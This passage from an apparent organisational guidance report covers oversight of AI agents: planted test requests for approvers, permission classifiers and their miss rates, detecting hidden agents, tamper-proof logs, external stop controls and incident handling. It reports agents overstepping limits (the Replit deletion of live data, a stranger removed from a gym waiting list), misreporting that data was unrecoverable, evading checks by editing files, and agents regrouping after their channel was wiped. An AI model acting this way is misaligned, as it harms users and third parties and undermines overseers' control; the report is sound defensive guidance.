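Course attendance and self-reported caution do not show that training works. In the study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of the participants who recognised the risk said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not check whether they were once back at work.

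### Planted test cases

The most direct way to measure an approver's performance is to plant requests the organisation knows are harmful and see whether the approver rejects them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these requests "canaries" and suggests that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the approver. The system must refuse to carry out a planted request even if someone approves it.

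A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of planted requests that approvers catch. If they catch 16 of 20, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 45 of 50, the rate is 90% and the interval runs from about 78% to 97%. A team with few approvals will need most of a year to collect 50 results, and should report one figure for the whole team because each person's results would mean very little.

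The catch rate can still mislead. If the planted requests are cruder than real attacks, the rate will be too high. For the invoice office, a realistic request would use a familiar supplier's name with one digit changed in the account number, while an obviously fake supplier would test almost nothing. Colleagues may also warn each other that a test is under way. An approver who refuses everything would catch every planted request, so someone also has to check how many refusals of real requests were justified.

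A test may also make people more careful only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers corrected 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the obvious failure and the hidden mistake. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to spread planted requests unpredictably over the year instead of running a test week.

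### Override rates and response times

An override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that people refuse or change. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether those decisions were correct. Suppose two approvers each refuse ten of 1,000 proposed payments, an override rate of 1%. One refuses ten fraudulent payments, while the other refuses ten genuine ones and approves the fraudulent ones.

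A falling rejection rate may mean that the agent has improved or that approvers have stopped reading its requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people disagree with the agent less as its work becomes more complex, which would be suspicious. The organisation can also have a second person review a sample of approved requests without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

Very short response times are a warning sign. An approver who accepts a 40-page contract in two seconds cannot have read it. But a long response time does not prove care, because the approver may have opened the request and then left it. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues spent longest on the screen with the chronological log, but approved more harmful requests with it than with the screen that stated the consequence.

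If managers set targets for these measures, staff will learn to meet them, for example by waiting 30 seconds before clicking when that is the minimum review time. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose such monitoring, also warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Recording results by team and type of request avoids much of that problem.

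### Automated screening

The 89% in Anthropic's experiment applies to clearly dangerous commands. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the limits vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that its classifier did not check edits to files inside the project, and agents could often get the same result by editing a file instead of running a command.

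In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in three companies' products. When given the users' original requests, the automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. More capable models did not reliably do better. In most cases, the information given to the checker did not include the necessary rule. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without telling it to delete only the user's own.

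When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and repeated the checks, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received the rules and repeated 384 tasks, they proposed no actions outside the limits. This is good evidence for defining permitted uses precisely and giving them to both the agent and its checker.

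A supplier's headline figure can hide how much each safeguard contributed. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance, and is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. A buyer should ask for the classifier's miss rate and false-block rate on tasks like the buyer's own, and plant test cases to check the classifier as well as human approvers.

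### Tighter permissions

Removing a permission from an agent works regardless of how alert the approvers are. If 40 of the company's 100 harmful requests were attempts to delete records, removing the agent's ability to delete would prevent all 40, whereas human approval with a catch rate of 13.6% would stop about five.

To measure this remedy, the organisation should count harmful results, here lost records, rather than blocked attempts. Agents often try another method after a refusal, so a fall in attempted deletions may mean only that the agent has started to overwrite the records instead. The official figures will also look better if staff move the work to an unregistered agent.

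### Approval as the main safeguard or for a few actions

Those who want to keep people at the centre of oversight argue that no test or classifier can anticipate everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues accept that people supervise agents badly and that supervising erodes the skills it requires. They conclude that organisations should support approvers with better screens, breaks, rotation and practice, and reject the idea that better-behaved models will soon make human oversight unnecessary. An approver may also know something that no rule contains, for example that a supplier's owner has just died. The law also requires a person to make some decisions about people.

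The opposing view is that an approval that stops one harmful action in seven gives false reassurance, and that people should make fewer decisions. Anthropic has acted on this view by making auto mode the default for many customers. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting an automatic gate handle the clear cases and send people the ones where it lacks evidence. Experienced users already seem to be moving in this direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interruption is a good substitute for approval only if the person can act before the harm becomes permanent.

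Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. They still disagree about how much protection approval gives when people have only a few serious requests to consider. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even at the start of a session, so a short queue is not enough by itself. Volunteers using the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 76%, which is more encouraging, but they were expecting trouble. The evidence is thin, and none of these experiments followed trained approvers who saw a handful of important requests a day for several months.

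On present evidence, approval should not be the main safeguard for thousands of routine requests. Tight permissions and automated screening are better suited to those. Approval is more defensible for a few consequential actions, if approvers have the evidence, the time and the knowledge to judge them. The shop's 44 refund decisions a month fit that description, but the shop still doesn't know how well its approvers do. Its policy could say:

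> We rely on human approval only where we have tested it. Each year, the agent's owner plants at least 50 realistic harmful requests among the real ones, at unpredictable times. Approvers know about these tests, and the system never carries out a planted request. If approvers catch less than 90% of them, the owner lowers the agent's limits until the approvers pass a new test. A second person checks a sample of real approvals and refusals every month. We use the results to improve requests, training and workloads, never to rate individual employees.

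The standard of 45 is a choice. A team that catches exactly 45 could have a true catch rate as low as 78%, so the shop should still set the agent's limits low enough that the shop could afford the refunds its approvers miss.

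## Detecting breaches, stopping agents and handling incidents

Besides testing its approvers, an organisation has to check whether staff follow the rest of its policy. It has to search its computers and accounts for unregistered agents, and it needs reliable logs to tell whether registered agents stay within their limits.

### Finding unregistered agents

The easiest check is to compare the registry with the agents that are running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends doing this periodically and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. But this check can miss an agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's own login.

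Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how to find such agents on company computers that run Windows. They distinguish four sources of unapproved agents:

- A well-intentioned employee installs an agent to work faster, often without knowing that a policy exists.
- A builder writes a script that calls a model and runs commands. It has no product name or installer.
- An agent installs software, writes scripts or schedules tasks that nobody approved.
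- An evader hides an agent deliberately, for example by renaming it or running it in a virtual machine.

They consider well-intentioned employees the largest group, and did not design their detector to catch evaders.

Agents that create other agents could make the problem grow quickly. In Canale and Soulis's model, the number of unapproved tools next month is

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here Xₜ is the number of unapproved tools this month, δ is the share that the organisation retires each month, φ is the share that can create further tools, and σ is how many each of those creates a month. The last term, ρAₜ, is the number of tools that employees make with their agents. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially. For example, if a fifth of the tools can create others and each makes one every two months, σφ is 0.1, so the organisation has to retire more than 10% of all unapproved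 tools every month. The model can't be used to predict growth because nobody has measured σ, but it is useful for identifying which quantities matter.

### How the detector works

Searching for known product names misses home-made scripts, while searching for typical agent behaviour can flag ordinary software. For example, a program that installs other software may keep an encrypted connection open and run commands, as an agent does. Canale and Soulis call a harmless program a "behavioural twin" if it acts exactly like an agent but connects to a non-AI service.

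Their open-source program, Agent Detector, therefore looks for programs that connect to known AI services and checks whether they also run commands. It also uses evidence from installed software, settings files and traces of recent use. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and 184 addresses or address ranges of AI services. It is designed to scan each computer every hour.

Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were behavioural twins. They ran the test five times and counted a detection if it occurred in most runs:

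| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural methods flagged all three artificial agents, but also flagged a routine software installation. The name search missed the three agents because none was a known product, although it did find real AI tools on the laptop.

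The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector would work in a company. It missed two of the 12 agents in two of the five runs. Its developers had also corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on the same test. It detected 11 agents when run with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run it. Even without these problems, a score of 12 out of 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

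### What the scans miss

The main weakness of these scans is timing. In a separate experiment, only 15 of 40 scans at random moments caught an agent that worked intermittently. If hourly scans were independent, the chance of catching such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day would be about 98% (1 − 0.625⁸). An agent that worked for only an hour would probably escape.

Some agents are harder to detect even if they run all day. For many AI services, the detector relies on the computer's temporary record of recently used internet names, and in the tests those entries expired within five minutes. If an agent opens one connection in the morning and keeps it open, the detector can therefore identify it only for the first few minutes. Agents that use Anthropic's models remain identifiable for longer because Anthropic publishes fixed address ranges for its service.

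The detector also missed a script that ran for five seconds, an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary. It doesn't cover agents that run entirely in the cloud, and it ignores browser connections by design.

An organisation should never treat a clean scan as proof that a computer has no agents. It can also check network records, app permissions that employees have granted, and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Canale and Soulis suggest an alert when a computer sends no scan report for more than a day, since someone may have switched the detector off.

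### Staff privacy and an easy approved route

Agent Detector's hourly results build up into a timeline of when each person works with an agent, although the tool doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files and never stores passwords. The policy should specify who can see these results and when the organisation deletes them. For example, the organisation could keep individual results for 30 days and only departmental totals after that.

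Canale and Soulis explain that under the GDPR, a private employer would typically rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems rather than on consent, which employees are rarely free to refuse. Public authorities need a different legal basis for their official tasks. The employer has to inform staff and should assume it needs a data protection impact assessment. French law also requires employers with at least fifty staff to consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor employees.

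When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice with a link to the policy but never blocks anything. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents too early pushes people towards private devices and web services, where the organisation sees even less. That is a good reason to start with a notice, but not to leave an agent running once it has opened customer records.

An easy approved route may reduce hidden use because most employees who hide their use of AI want to finish their work rather than break rules. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Among those who regularly used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. The survey doesn't show that better approved tools would have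 changed these figures. An organisation could test this by letting one department register a low-risk agent in ten minutes, then comparing the number of hidden agents there and in other departments after three months.

### What to log

For registered agents, the log should let an investigator reconstruct any action without asking the agent. Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill of £1,840, which needs a clerk's approval. Its log entry might be:

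| Question | Sample entry | System that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Invoice 5582, by email from a known supplier, 09:14 | Mail system |
| What did the agent do? | FIN-014 called the payment tool, 09:15 | Approval gate |
| With which permission? | Permitted use FIN-014, payments up to £5,000 | Approval gate |
| Who approved it? | J. Moss, accounts clerk, 10:02, after opening the invoice and the order | Approval gate |
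| What changed? | £1,840 went to the account ending 4471, 10:03 | Bank |

One reference number should link all five parts. The entry should also record the versions of the model and its instructions, or nobody can tell whether an error began with an update.

Knowing where a request came from matters most when an attacker misuses a trusted agent. The logs in the Australian procurement scenario recorded only the agent's identity. If they had also recorded that the request came from a minor scheduling tool, for instance, an investigator would have had a starting point.

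Logs can expose confidential information. The Government of Canada tells departments to record the name, time and outcome of each tool call, but only the type of information the agent passed to the tool. Departments may record the values when oversight, security or the integrity of a programme requires it. A payment log needs the amount, but four digits of the account number may be enough to find the transaction.

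### Why the agent must not control its logs

The Government of Canada wants departments to keep a log of every action an agent takes, in a system that the agent cannot change. If the agent could edit its log, an attacker who took over the agent could erase the evidence, and a faulty agent could erase it by accident. An insider could also ask the agent to erase it, as in the scenario with the firewall logs.

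Even if an agent cannot delete log entries, they may be wrong if the agent writes them. For example, it may report that it sent a payment when the connection had failed. The systems that carry out the actions should therefore create the record, with the agent's own account in a separate, labelled field. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends checking agents' reports against system logs. If the invoice agent reports 31 payments and the bank shows 32, someone should investigate that day.

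An administrator who configured the agent badly has a reason to alter its log, so a different person should control the log.

### Why the stop control must sit outside the agent

A message telling an agent to stop is another instruction, which the model may misread or not receive until the current task ends. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a personal assistant built on OpenClaw suddenly began a mass deletion while Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was experimenting with it. In such a case, the owner needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the model following instructions.

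The Government of Canada requires a way to pause and disable an agent from outside the agentic system. In the invoice office, for example, the bank could refuse anything that arrives under the agent's identity. A stop button inside the agent's program is weaker because it may freeze along with the program.

The control also has to cover sub-agents, scheduled tasks and work already in a queue. Removing a single tool may not be enough. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face had been communicating on an improvised message board. OpenAI's staff accidentally wiped it, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days.

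Some stops should happen automatically. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the bank could suspend the invoice agent if it submits the same invoice number twice.

### Seven steps after an incident

Suppose the invoice agent pays three £900 invoices on Monday and pays the same three again on Tuesday. Each payment is too small to need approval, so nobody notices until a supplier calls on Wednesday.

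1. Pause the agent. The clerk who takes the call uses the stop control and holds any payments still in the queue. The clerk shouldn't have to prove that the agent is at fault first.
2. Revoke its credentials. The administrator cancels its keys and open sessions, including those of any sub-agents, because a paused agent may still have a working key that someone else could use.
3. Preserve the logs. The security team copies the logs, the agent's memory, its instructions and its settings before anyone repairs anything. When OpenAI's staff wiped the message board, they were fixing a server outage and did not know the board existed, as Axios reported. A well-meant repair can destroy evidence in the same way.
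4. Reverse what can be reversed. A clerk asks the three suppliers to return the money or credit it to the next bill. The agent should not do the repair, because whatever caused the first error may cause another.
5. Notify the people affected. Patel, the agent's owner, tells the finance director and the suppliers. If the incident exposed personal data, the GDPR normally gives the organisation 72 hours from discovering the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
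6. Find the cause. "The model made a mistake" is too shallow an answer. Here, the connection to the bank may have failed on Monday after the payments went out, and the rule to stop when a payment's status is unclear may have existed only in the agent's instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for causes across the whole system, including its people and procedures.
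7. Reopen deployment approval. The agent stays off until the approver has seen the cause, the correction and new test results.

The first three steps should take minutes, so the owner needs to rehearse them and keep the administrator's phone number outside the system that might fail. The Government of Canada suggests measuring the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of cases affected. A trivial error that staff can correct immediately, such as a badly worded draft, needs only a log entry.

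### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. According to SaaStr's own account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the app used the same database for development and live data, and the agent could write to it. After some queries returned no results, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

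The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Anyone handling an incident should therefore check what is recoverable with the backup system or the supplier, and never rely on the agent for this. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is equally poor evidence of the cause.

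Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and live databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version when the user publishes the app and approves them. Customers get 7 or 28 days of history for restoring live data, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. A company that discovers a deletion after a month therefore needs its own backup.

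### The waiting-list case

In the second incident, an Australian man, whom news reports call Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out gym class. According to Axios, the assistant found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it removed a stranger from the list. This was a private individual's assistant, but an employee's agent could do the same in a supplier's booking system.

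The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the booking software checked whether users had permission to book a class or join a queue, but not to remove someone else. Information Age reported that Andrew asked the assistant to undo the removal and it replied that it could not. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had told them.

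The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it. The notice describes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve outside services or other users.

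### Which clauses would have helped

These are judgements about how common policy clauses would have worked in the two cases:

| Clause | Replit deletion | Waiting-list removal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that builds software cannot write to live data | Would have prevented it | No help, because the list belonged to another company |
| A gate allows only listed commands | Would have blocked the deletion if the list left it out | Would have prevented it if the agent could join queues and cancel only its user's own bookings |
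| A person approves changes to other people's records | Would have helped only if a system enforced it | Would have helped if the request had named the stranger's place in the queue |
| Written instructions forbid the action | Failed despite eleven warnings | Might have made the removal less likely, but could not block it |
| Agents may do only low-risk tasks | Would have helped if the organisation had counted live data as high-risk | Little help, because booking a gym class looks harmless |
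| Every agent has a named owner | No help, because Lemkin was already supervising | Would not have prevented it, but would have settled who had to contact the gym |
| Staff test the backups | Would have shortened the confusion, but not prevented the deletion | No help, because only the gym's side could restore the place |

In the waiting-list case, whether approval worked would have depended on how the request was worded. Andrew might well have approved "move me up the list", but probably not "remove another customer from the list". The case also shows why an incident plan needs contact details for outside systems. An organisation whose agent did this would have to tell the gym about both the other customer and the flaw.

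### An illustrative exercise: the ticket-closing agent

Official guidance describes a hypothetical Canadian service agent that closed cases when it was only supposed to draft replies. Because the example is hypothetical, it is useful for a rehearsal. The times and numbers below are invented.

At 10:00, during a surge in requests, a client complains that the department closed their case without answering the question. The team has to stop the agent, find every affected case and decide what to tell clients. At 10:20 the organiser reveals that 140 cases have closed since 08:00, some correctly and some by staff. The log of the agent's commands contains only "reply" and "route", because the ticketing system closed the cases automatically. The team cannot separate the closures the agent caused from the others unless it also recorded what changed and which command led to each change. With that record,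 it can find them in one search.

In the Government of Canada's version with good safeguards, any attempt to close a case pauses the agent and alerts the team. Staff also have a one-click stop button and a tested procedure for reopening cases. The organiser can remove one safeguard at a time and measure how many more clients the failure affects. The team can also learn, before a real surge, whether anyone can find the stop button within five minutes.

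### Proportionate sanctions

An organisation that punishes everyone who admits to an unregistered agent will hear fewer admissions. A fair response depends on what the person knew, what harm followed and whether they concealed it:

- For a first, harmless breach, explain the rule and give the employee ten working days to register the agent or remove it. Pause it in the meantime if it can open confidential data or change anything.
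- For a repeated or careless breach, withdraw the employee's permission to build agents until they have retrained, and involve their manager.
- For deliberate concealment, tampering with logs or bypassing a control, use the ordinary disciplinary procedure.

The same rules should apply to managers. If a manager told an employee to use an unapproved agent to meet a deadline, punishing only the employee would be unfair. The organisation should also check whether the employee had asked for approval and waited six weeks for an answer.

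A detector's report is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove misconduct. Canale and Soulis found that background services of two AI products ran whether or not anyone was using the products. They also warn that a record of someone accepting the policy notice does not prove the person read it, because any program running under that person's account could create the same record.

### Exceptions that expire

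Some breaches happen because a rule doesn't fit the work. A finance team might need its invoice agent to pay up to £8,000 for a month while it closes the accounts of a company it has bought. If the team can't request a temporary exception, it may quietly raise the limit and forget to lower it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends expiry times and a record of who granted what whenever an agent delegates authority. The same rule suits exceptions that people grant:

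> An exception must name the rule it relaxes, the agent, the reason, the extra safeguards and an end date no more than 90 days away. The person who would approve the agent's launch decides whether to grant the exception, and may not be the person who requested it. The agent's extra access must end automatically on the end date. An exception may be renewed once, after a new review. Nobody may grant an exception to an absolute ban.

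The limit on renewals matters because an exception renewed every quarter is in effect a permanent rule that nobody has properly assessed. If three teams ask for the same exception, the organisation should consider changing the rule.

### Reviewing the policy

A yearly review is a reasonable minimum, with an earlier one after a serious incident, a relevant change in the law or a major new feature from a supplier. The reviewers should look at incidents, exceptions, refused requests and unregistered agents together. If ten unregistered agents all summarise meetings, the organisation probably needs an approved tool for that. The Government of Canada also tells departments to look for evidence of bias and for different outcomes across groups of people, which a count of incidents would miss.

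If the organisation finds 12 unregistered agents one year and 40 the next, staff may be hiding more of them, or the detector may have improved. To help distinguish between these explanations, the organisation could plant a few harmless test agents each year and count how many the detector finds.

### Retiring an agent

When nobody needs an agent any longer, the Government of Canada wants departments to remove its access, archive the records they must keep and write down what they learned.

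Before retiring an agent, its owner should find out who relies on it. If the invoice office retires its agent without telling the clerks to resume processing invoices, suppliers may go unpaid. After a planned handover, the administrator revokes the agent's keys, cancels its scheduled tasks and checks for scripts or sub-agents that it created. Someone then tries the old credentials on every connected system to confirm that they no longer work.

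The register should keep a retired agent's entry, with the status "retired", the retirement date and the location of the logs. A supplier may question a payment two years later, when the entry may be the only way to find out which agent made it and who owned that agent.
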